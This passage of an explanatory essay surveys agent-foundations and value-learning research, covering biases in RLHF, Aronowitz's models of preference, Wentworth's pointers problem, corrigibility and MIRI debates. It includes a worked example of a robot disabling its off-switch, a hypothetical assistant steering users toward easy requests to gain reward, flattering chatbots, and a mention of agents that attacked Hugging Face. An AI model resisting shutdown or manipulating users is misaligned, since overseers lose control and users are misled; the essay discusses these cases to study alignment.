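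If the newcomer is also Boltzmann rational, the machine can estimate her whole reward function, with an error that depends on how often she visits each place. But a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the exact value of every option, including those she has barely tried, and the paper acknowledges that this is unrealistic given the limits of human reasoning. Wentworth described the same trade-off for theorems about agents in general, where realistic assumptions tend to give weak conclusions.

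A machine may not be able to identify even a single, well-understood bias just by watching someone's behavior. *From Observation to Intervention* (October 2026) studies people who learn more from good news than from bad. A novelist with this bias might give compliments twice the weight of criticisms, so three compliments would outweigh four criticisms and leave her encouraged. An unbiased novelist who received compliments twice as strong would react in the same way, so an observer who doesn't know how strong the compliments were can't tell the two apart. The difference matters for a chatbot that flatters its users, because a biased user who hears only agreement never gets the feedback that would correct them. An experimenter who controls the feedback could presumably separate the two cases, but only if the bias is of the expected type.

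*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) keeps the Boltzmann formula but changes β from one rater response to another. Suppose either answer A is better than answer B by 1 unit of utility, or B is better than A by 1. If a rater chooses A, the odds that A is better rise by a factor of e^β, which is 2.7 when β is 1 but only 1.1 when β is 0.1. Lowering β therefore means the choice has little effect on the reward model. Some earlier methods lowered β for every response to a question that seemed likely to mislead people, which also discounted the answers of raters who weren't misled. Adjusting β for each response avoids this, but someone still has to decide which responses show a bias.

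People may also choose badly because they are wrong about the world. Someone who keeps pressing a disconnected lift button wants the lift, but a machine that assumes their beliefs are accurate will conclude that they like pressing buttons. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a method by Gong and Zhang that infers a person's mistaken beliefs along with their reward function. It also cites a 2021 finding that irrationality can make rewards easier to infer, as in the example of Priya's apples, provided that the machine models the irrationality correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone isn't enough to tell whether the machine has modelled it correctly.

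### Which part of a person is the preference

The philosopher Sara Aronowitz, in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, argues that the ambiguity remains even between sensible theories, so using common sense to rule out absurd planners, like most of those in Armstrong and Mindermann's table, would not remove it. A diner slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles. When she notices that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which she likes less than the Xi'an ones, she starts leaning towards the Xi'an noodles. An option she would never choose has changed her choice between the other two. Psychologists have found this pattern in many experiments.

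One explanation is what Aronowitz calls the structural model, adapted from the psychologist Andrew Howes and colleagues. In this model, the diner has a fixed ranking of dishes but can consult it only through noisy samples. The Xi'an noodles clearly beat the Lanzhou ones, which is a hint that they rank quite high, so she is making sensible use of limited information about herself.

In the dispositional model, which she adapts from the philosopher Thomas Icard, the diner's preferences are simply tendencies to produce those samples. Icard illustrates this with a Galton box, in which balls fall through rows of pegs and pile up in a bell curve, although nothing in the box stores a bell curve.

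Aronowitz builds the two models to have the same equations and predict the same choices. In the structural model, the diner's preferences are consistent, but her choices don't always match them. In the dispositional model, her choices always express her preferences, but those preferences don't form one fixed ranking. A machine that orders dinner for her should look for a hidden ranking if the structural model is right, but not if the dispositional model is right, because then no such ranking exists.

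Aronowitz doubts that any of the usual methods can decide between the models:

- Ideal decision theory defines preferences by their role in choice, so it doesn't distinguish between two agents that always choose alike.
- Brain research might find an explicit ranking, which would count against the dispositional model. But failing to find one would not refute the structural model, because nobody has a criterion for what a stored preference would look like.
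- Simplicity helps only in extreme cases. A fixed ranking is the better explanation of someone whose choices hardly ever vary, and explains very little about someone whose choices are nearly random. People seem to be somewhere in between.

She doesn't claim that the question is unanswerable, but she thinks answering it will take new, partly normative standards, such as standards of efficiency or partial coherence for imperfect agents. Her conclusion is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's, although she reaches hers without considering perverse planners.

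### Values that refer to a person's own picture of the world

Irrationality isn't the only obstacle. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth imagines a person who is a perfect Bayesian expected utility maximiser and argues that a machine would still struggle to learn what she values. Her utility depends on things such as trees and other people's happiness, which she never observes directly. She infers them from what she sees and hears, so they are variables in her world model. (Statisticians call them latent variables.)

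Her behaviour depends only on her estimates of these variables, and only on those she thinks she can affect. She may care whether a stranger on another continent is happy, but if she can't affect the stranger's happiness, her choices won't reveal that she cares. Paul de Font-Reaulx argues similarly in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that people care about much more than their actions can show, so a machine has to predict most of their values from a limited sample.

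A machine can also mistake a person's estimates for her values. Suppose it shows her pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. Some of these worlds include a genocide in a remote country, but she notices it only when the pictures include news reports of mass graves. She ranks only those worlds low because of the genocide, and the machine wrongly infers that she wants mass killings kept out of the news. Asking her to rank the machine's possible actions instead would work only if she could foresee their consequences. Some actions might not fit into her world model at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a medieval farmer's.

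A person may care about things that do not exist. If she values the happiness of ghosts, she wants the ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are, but no fact about the world corresponds to their happiness. A machine that adopts her world model will repeat her mistakes, but a better model may not contain the things she values. An embedded agent that improves its model of physics faces the same difficulty.

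Ghosts are a special case, and Wentworth accepts that many human concepts do refer to something. Trees, for example, form a pattern that even an alien would find useful for making predictions, because examining one tree tells you about others. Language models may also make the problem easier than it looked when he wrote the post. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that these models have learned roughly what many evaluative words mean from human writing.

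But a system can understand what someone means by "happy" without aiming to make anyone happy, so its developers would still have to connect its objective to that concept. People also have their own ways of coping when something they value turns out not to exist. Someone who leaves food out for her grandmother's ghost might stop once she no longer believes in ghosts, or she might decide that she was really honouring her grandmother's memory. A machine that used a general rule to translate her concepts into its own could easily make the wrong choice for her.

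### Whether preferences are the right target

All these methods are meant to recover a person's preferences so that a machine can satisfy them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this approach preferentist and think it is a mistake, except for systems with narrow tasks. They reject rational choice theory both as a description of people and as a standard for people or machines.

They argue that it leaves out too much as a description. Someone might have to choose between a democracy where she risks poverty and a comfortable life in a country without political freedom. She may have one of Thornley's preferential gaps between the two, which no utility function can represent. A reward function that scores each moment separately also cannot easily represent promises, because whether an action keeps a promise depends on what the person said earlier. A utility function over whole histories avoids this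 problem, but it is too flexible to be learned from behaviour, as Shah's robot showed.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons. They propose modelling a decision in three stages. Someone choosing a job first evaluates each offer by separate values, such as pay and usefulness to others. She then weighs these values against one another as far as she can, which may leave some offers unranked. Finally, she decides. A machine that modelled her reasons for turning down one job could predict what she would think of a new kind of offer, which it couldn't do from a ranking of the old offers alone.

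Their case against expected utility as a standard draws on Thornley's agent with gaps in its preferences and on Bales's doubts about whether coherence is worth the effort. They also cite Modibo Camara's result that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can feasibly compute choices that obey the axioms. An agent with limited computing power may therefore have to settle for approximations. The standard also does not specify which preferences are worth having.

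Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest systems whose preferences are complete only within a task, rather than systems with one consistent ranking of everything. Suppose an assistant earns a reward of 10 for handling an easy request well and 6 for a hard one. If it maximises its total reward, it gains 4 each time it persuades a user to replace a hard request with an easy one. Under their proposal, the assistant would rank the outcomes of any one series of requests but have no preference between outcomes of different series, so it would have no reason to influence what people ask for. They admit that nobody knows how to build this into large systems.

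More broadly, they propose aligning AI systems with standards for the roles those systems fill. They argue that RLHF already does something like this, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or truthful, not whether they personally want it. On their account, a good assistant stays uncertain about what the user values, leaves the hardest choices to the user and may refuse to harm others. They think each type of system should follow standards that the people it affects could agree on, and they reject setting those standards by adding up everyone's utilities.

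This proposal reduces how much a machine has to infer. An assistant that leaves the choice between two countries to the user doesn't need to know how she ranks them. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that assistants must still learn what each user wants. Raters who judge whether an answer is helpful also have biases, so a system that learns its role from their judgements needs assumptions about which ones were mistaken. The proposal also works best when there is someone to ask. A system that runs a warehouse overnight, or looks after a patient who can't speak, will sometimes have to act on a guess about what people would want.

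## What each kind of theory offers alignment

Alignment researchers hope to use theories of agency for several purposes, including learning what people want. Ideal-agent theory might clarify ideas that engineers use loosely, or even supply a design for an aligned agent. Descriptive theory might let researchers identify a trained system's goals, influence which goals it acquires, or direct it toward human values. All of these approaches have missing steps, and researchers disagree about which deserves the most effort.

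### From concepts to a hand-built agent

MacDermott expects both branches to help answer basic questions, such as whether intelligent systems must be agents, whether agents inevitably choose actions for their results, and whether we should expect a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly outrun whatever had kept it aligned. He also asks whether corrigibility, meaning that a system lets people correct it or switch it off, is a real and coherent property.

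A small calculation shows why corrigibility needs clarifying. Suppose a robot gets a utility of 10 if it finishes its job and 0 if its operator switches it off first, and the chance of being switched off is 30 per cent. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 7. If disabling the switch reduces its utility by 1, it can get 9 instead, so it disables the switch. The designer could raise the utility of being switched off to 10. The robot would then leave the switch alone, but it would also have no reason to repair the switch if it broke. If the designer raised the utility to 11, the robot would try to get itself switched off.

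Obedience alone isn't a satisfactory definition of corrigibility either. Donald Hobson, commenting on the essay *Agent foundations*, observed that an empty Python terminal is in a sense already corrigible, since it does whatever anyone tells it in Python. The definition clearly leaves something out, but it is hard to say what. Cole Wyeth, in *We are confused about agency* (2026), links the problem to a wider one that Abram Demski might call understanding trust. People need to know when to trust what an AI system tells them, and a corrigible system has to trust the people who correct it.

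A theorist would first have to define corrigibility so that it covers cases like the broken switch, and then prove that a capable agent can have it. Developers would still need a way to give the property to a system they train, and an existence proof wouldn't help much with that.

The most ambitious hope for ideal-agent theory is that researchers who understood the ideal well enough might build an aligned agent by hand instead of training one, or as MacDermott puts it, "out of toothpicks and rubber bands". In 2023 he thought this hope had already faded, because ordinary AI was improving so fast that building an agent by hand would probably take too long.

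AIXI and the logical inductor are too slow to use, so a designer would need a practical algorithm and would also have to give it the right goal. Wyeth points out that even agents with a sound theoretical basis tend to become opaque as they run. A designer who understood every line of an approximation to AIXI might still be unable to tell what it had learned after a year of observations. Wyeth adds that self-improving systems derived from theory tend to be less practical than cruder machine learning.

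Alex Altair of Dovetail has a more modest version of the hope in *Agent foundations*. He wants to find the right mathematical concepts for corrigible agents and for powerful optimisers that don't rapidly improve themselves, and to prove theorems that would help people build them safely. This leaves open how much of these systems people would build by hand.

### From a network's weights to its goals

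Descriptive theory can start from a trained system. MacDermott thinks that if researchers could find a system's goals and world model from its weights alone, they could probably check whether it was aligned. They might even edit its goals, or locate the part of its world model that represents something people care about.

Wentworth's *The Plan* (2021) proposes first sorting out the basic confusions about agency, then building an AI that correctly learns human values and optimises for them. Wentworth put the chance of this working in time at better than even. Much of the plan depends on what he calls a thermometer of abstraction, a device that would find high-level concepts such as "tree" inside a system and display them in a standard form. Researchers could use it to check whether a network has a concept of human values, or to look for smaller agents inside the network.

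One reader of *The Plan*, Charlie Steiner, asked how anyone would know that the concept the device labelled "tree" was what people mean by a tree. Another expected the search for agents to be computationally intractable in the worst case. Worst cases might also be common, since an agent can benefit from being hard to find. A third, Joe Collman, worried that a tool with guarantees would be too slow and that every faster version would lose the guarantees. He was still cautiously optimistic, because developers could choose to train a kind of network that is easy to measure, provided it performed competitively.

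No existing test for agency can start from unlabelled weights. Researchers would also have to distinguish a goal from other information the network stores, and show that an edited goal stays edited in situations they haven't tested. In language models, it isn't obvious where to look for a goal. In the grid experiments, the prompt supplied the target, so someone who examined only the weights could not have found it.

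MacDermott thinks shard theory has the less ambitious aim of understanding agency well enough to guide how goals form during training. This wouldn't require a general method for reading goals, but developers would have to predict which goals a given set of examples and rewards will produce. The maze-solving network, which ended up heading sometimes for the cheese and sometimes for the corner, shows how hard that could be. Developers would need to know in advance which accidental regularities a network will pick up, and shard theory does not yet offer a way to calculate this.

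Learning human values, the second step of Wentworth's plan, requires assumptions about human error that observation can't supply. It also requires a way to connect a system's objective to things that may exist only in a person's picture of the world. Some readers doubted that learning values should come first. Koen Holtman preferred methods of control, such as limiting how far ahead a system plans. Jon Garcia replied that control might be easier but wouldn't last, because somebody would eventually change the settings. Holtman answered that somebody could also tamper with a value learner to make it learn only the values of a group that wanted to rule everyone else. Better inference would not remove that danger, because it comes from the choice of whom to learn from.

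### Does one kind of theory come first?

Issa Rice and David Manheim argued in 2022 that describing agents in general is harder than building one, and MacDermott replied that the two tasks are simply different. Wyeth points out in another dispute that it is often easier to design something that works predictably than to verify something arbitrary, which partly supports Rice and Manheim. For example, programmers can write a program and prove it correct, but no general method can verify every program. So designing one agent is probably the easier task if the aim is a guarantee. But AI companies train their systems, and a guarantee about a purpose-built agent wouldn't apply to trained systems. MacDermott's reply holds for people who want something weaker than a guarantee, such as a rough prediction of what a trained system will do.

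In an exchange with Scott Garrabrant in the comments under *The Plan*, Wentworth argued that starting from ideals makes researchers miss important questions. He was responding to a view of agency as a pipeline from the prescriptive to the descriptive, which presumably means working out how an agent should act and then expecting capable agents to act roughly that way. His counterexamples were the modularity of organisms and the survival of gamblers who follow the Kelly rule. We should expect both patterns in real agents, but neither follows from a principle about how an agent ought to act. He also thought that theorists who start from ideals tend to skip the questions of what an optimiser is and what goals are, although many of their principles make no sense without answers. He had seen no sign of a key principle that researchers who start by describing real agents would miss.

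Wentworth's example of the drawback was research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on agents that copy themselves, which looks to him like a first model of evolution. A researcher could add small random changes to the copies and compare the results with how evolution behaves. MIRI had instead studied proof systems that prove things about their successors. That approach suits someone designing an AI with provable guarantees but would be an odd way to study evolution.

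Garrabrant, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI, replied that the institute had always mainly studied agency in general. He thought that three periods of MIRI, with almost entirely different people, had converged on this subject because it is a natural one. The published papers were more about AI than the ideas behind them were, and he believed that *Embedded Agency* didn't mention AI at all before editing. He also told Wentworth that MIRI's lack of progress should count against Wentworth's programme at least as much as if MIRI had spent half as long on that programme. He didn't think this was a large adjustment, because MIRI had averaged only about four public-facing researchers in the field over the previous decade.

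Wentworth and Garrabrant still differed over reflection, meaning an agent's reasoning about itself. Wentworth expected that one could understand the agency of a bacterium without fully understanding a human's, but not the reverse, and Garrabrant agreed. Wentworth therefore wanted to begin with agents that don't reflect. But he also expected reflection to be central to any rapid self-improvement by AI. Researchers who start with bacteria and markets might eventually reach the question of how an agent can trust a smarter successor, which designers have studied for years. If AI systems start redesigning themselves soon, however, that may be too late.

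### Whether limited agents have a clean theory

Both branches would benefit from a compact theory of agents with limited time and computing power, but Wyeth doubts that one exists. Some of his colleagues say "we are confused about agency" when they argue for delaying AI until certain mathematics is done. Wyeth thinks, with about 65 per cent confidence, that "confused" is the wrong word. Economics, game theory, statistics and learning theory already share many powerful concepts, and agency may just be complicated.

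Wyeth compares agency to life. All organisms are products of evolution and subject to thermodynamics, and they mostly store their genes as DNA, but they work through many different mechanisms. He expects the same of agents. He thinks expected utility maximisation works quite well for ideal agents, but that its failures elsewhere don't imply that an equally elegant theory of bounded agents exists. Different models might suit different aspects of agency, with some general principles in common.

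The alignment researcher Richard Ngo replied that the colleagues' phrase means, more specifically, that expected utility maximisation is the current paradigm and has enough anomalies to suggest that a much better one exists. He thinks researchers should use the clearest anomalies as clues, even those with no obvious bearing on safety. Physicists before Einstein could have pointed to many accurate equations involving space and time, but they would have been wrong to conclude that they understood space and time.

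Wyeth answered that progress outside physics rarely consists of one elegant theory replacing another. He compared making AI safe to landing on the Moon rather than to discovering relativity. Ngo then accepted that his criticism relied on there being a clean theory of bounded agents to discover, and said he hadn't realised this was their main disagreement.

Another commenter argued that a complete theory of bounded agents should become the theory of ideal agents as the bounds are relaxed. Wyeth pointed out that this is a condition any clean theory would have to meet, not a reason to think one exists. His logic seems right. Another commenter agreed that no elegant theory would be complete, but thought a great deal of simplification might still be possible. A laptop's operating system has to be complicated because it handles a keyboard, a screen, a network and so on, yet its layers and standard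 algorithms make it far easier to understand than unstructured machine code.

So far the results resemble Wyeth's picture more than Ngo's. The theorems about world models, for example, need different assumptions and proofs depending on whether the agent randomises and how much of its environment it can see. This is weak evidence, since a unifying theory often comes after a collection of separate results, but it does favour working on particular problems in the meantime. Wyeth suggests working out what it would mean for a learning system's knowledge to be readable, and what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it.

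### Theorems without experiments

Altair caused a dispute in August 2025 by writing in *Agent foundations* that he found it hard to see how experiments would be relevant to his work, which consists of reading mathematics, thinking and trying to prove theorems. The powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist, and creating one to study it would be far too dangerous. Existing AI models, he says, don't display the phenomenon he studies. He believes researchers already have enough information about agents and only need to understand it.

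Altair takes the theory of computation as his model. People designed general-purpose programming languages before they had general-purpose computers, and worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before building a quantum computer. He also says that Alan Turing developed his theory in order to build better computers, which seems to be wrong. Readers pointed out that Turing's 1936 paper answered a question in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert, and Altair said he wasn't very confident of his account. The correction doesn't weaken his main argument, since Turing's theory proved useful anyway.

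An anonymous critic replied under *Agent foundations* that people remember the mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the much larger amount that didn't. Computation may have been unusually easy to formalise. Researchers can also study two kinds of partial agent, humans and current AI models, and experiments on the models are cheap. The critic saw no reason to trust a theory of agency that doesn't describe either of these to describe the first powerful AI systems, which will probably be messy too. By studying the systems they want to align, researchers could find out how far those systems behave like agents at all.

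The critic supported this with an old remark of Ngo's that reasoning about intelligence by analogy with physics was a mistake. Ngo then joined the discussion to say that his position had changed dramatically and that people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

A reader called aysja defended theory by listing ideas that began in thought, including relativity, information theory and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that hereditary material would be an aperiodic crystal. Aysja also noted that most experiments fail too, so a high failure rate doesn't count against theory in particular. The critic answered that those ideas succeeded because scientists went on to check them. This is a good reply for the physics and biology, but researchers can develop a theory for years without experiments and still check it later.

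Altair's position was closer to this than his essay suggested. By "experiments" he had meant things like training networks, and he worries constantly about whether his assumptions match reality. He intends to work out how to apply his theory once he has one that makes strong claims. After more than three years he didn't have one, and he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more.

Nate Showell compared agent foundations to string theory, which studies energies far beyond what experiments can reach. In his view, its researchers reason about idealised superintelligent systems and use humans and existing AI only as targets to fit their models to, without making testable predictions about current or near-future systems. Altair denied that he works this way and said he wants a theory that makes such predictions. Showell said he would like to see those predictions.

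Wyeth had predicted that language models would be reasonably good, without further training, at predicting data drawn from the universal distribution, which is roughly the preference for short programs that AIXI uses, and apparently they are. He also mentioned Peter Bloem's result that training first on a similar task improves a model's later predictions of text. Wyeth called the connection very loose. His prediction is a real one, but it concerns how models learn to predict, not their goals or how they choose. It would be stronger evidence if a rival account of language models had predicted that they would fail.

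A better example from descriptive theory is the experiment by Richens and colleagues, which showed that an assumption in their theorem was too strong. Later theorems about average performance relaxed it. Altair may not need experiments to find his definitions, but a theory meant to cover existing agents can fail in ways its author won't notice without examining some of them.

The most important AI systems may not be agents. In the discussion under MacDermott's post, DragonGod preferred to speak of models of intelligent systems, because foundation models don't fit the description of an agent well. (A foundation model is a large network, such as a language model, that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses.) This objection was stronger in early 2023 than it is now. Developers have since given such models tools and long tasks, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued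 an aim for days. The objection may still hold for the network on its own, which might contain no lasting goal and yet produce an agent whenever someone gives it a task and the means to act. A theory of agents would then apply to the running system, and researchers would need another theory to explain which agents a network can produce.

### What the research groups do now

MIRI has largely turned to other work. Wyeth wrote in 2026 that it now focuses on interventions such as education and communication. He thinks this makes some sense, because MIRI, unlike most of humanity, arguably understands agency well enough to recognise that nobody is prepared to build superintelligence safely.

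Research on ideal agents continues elsewhere. Wyeth and Hutter still work on AIXI, and in 2025 Meulemans and colleagues at Google, together with Hutter, published their theory of embedded agents. According to Wyeth, most established programmes now focus on a particular confusion that seems relevant to safety. He names Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel as exceptions who are tackling agency as a whole, and thinks they should continue.

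On the descriptive side, Dovetail is trying to state and prove a theorem about agent structure, while researchers at Google DeepMind have worked on detecting agents and extracting their world models. Wentworth still wants to work out the core of the theory before applying it, possibly with help from AI. In *The Plan*, written at the end of 2021, he expected the field to have a general roadmap and a set of tools within about five years. In 2025 Altair was still working out which mathematical objects to study.
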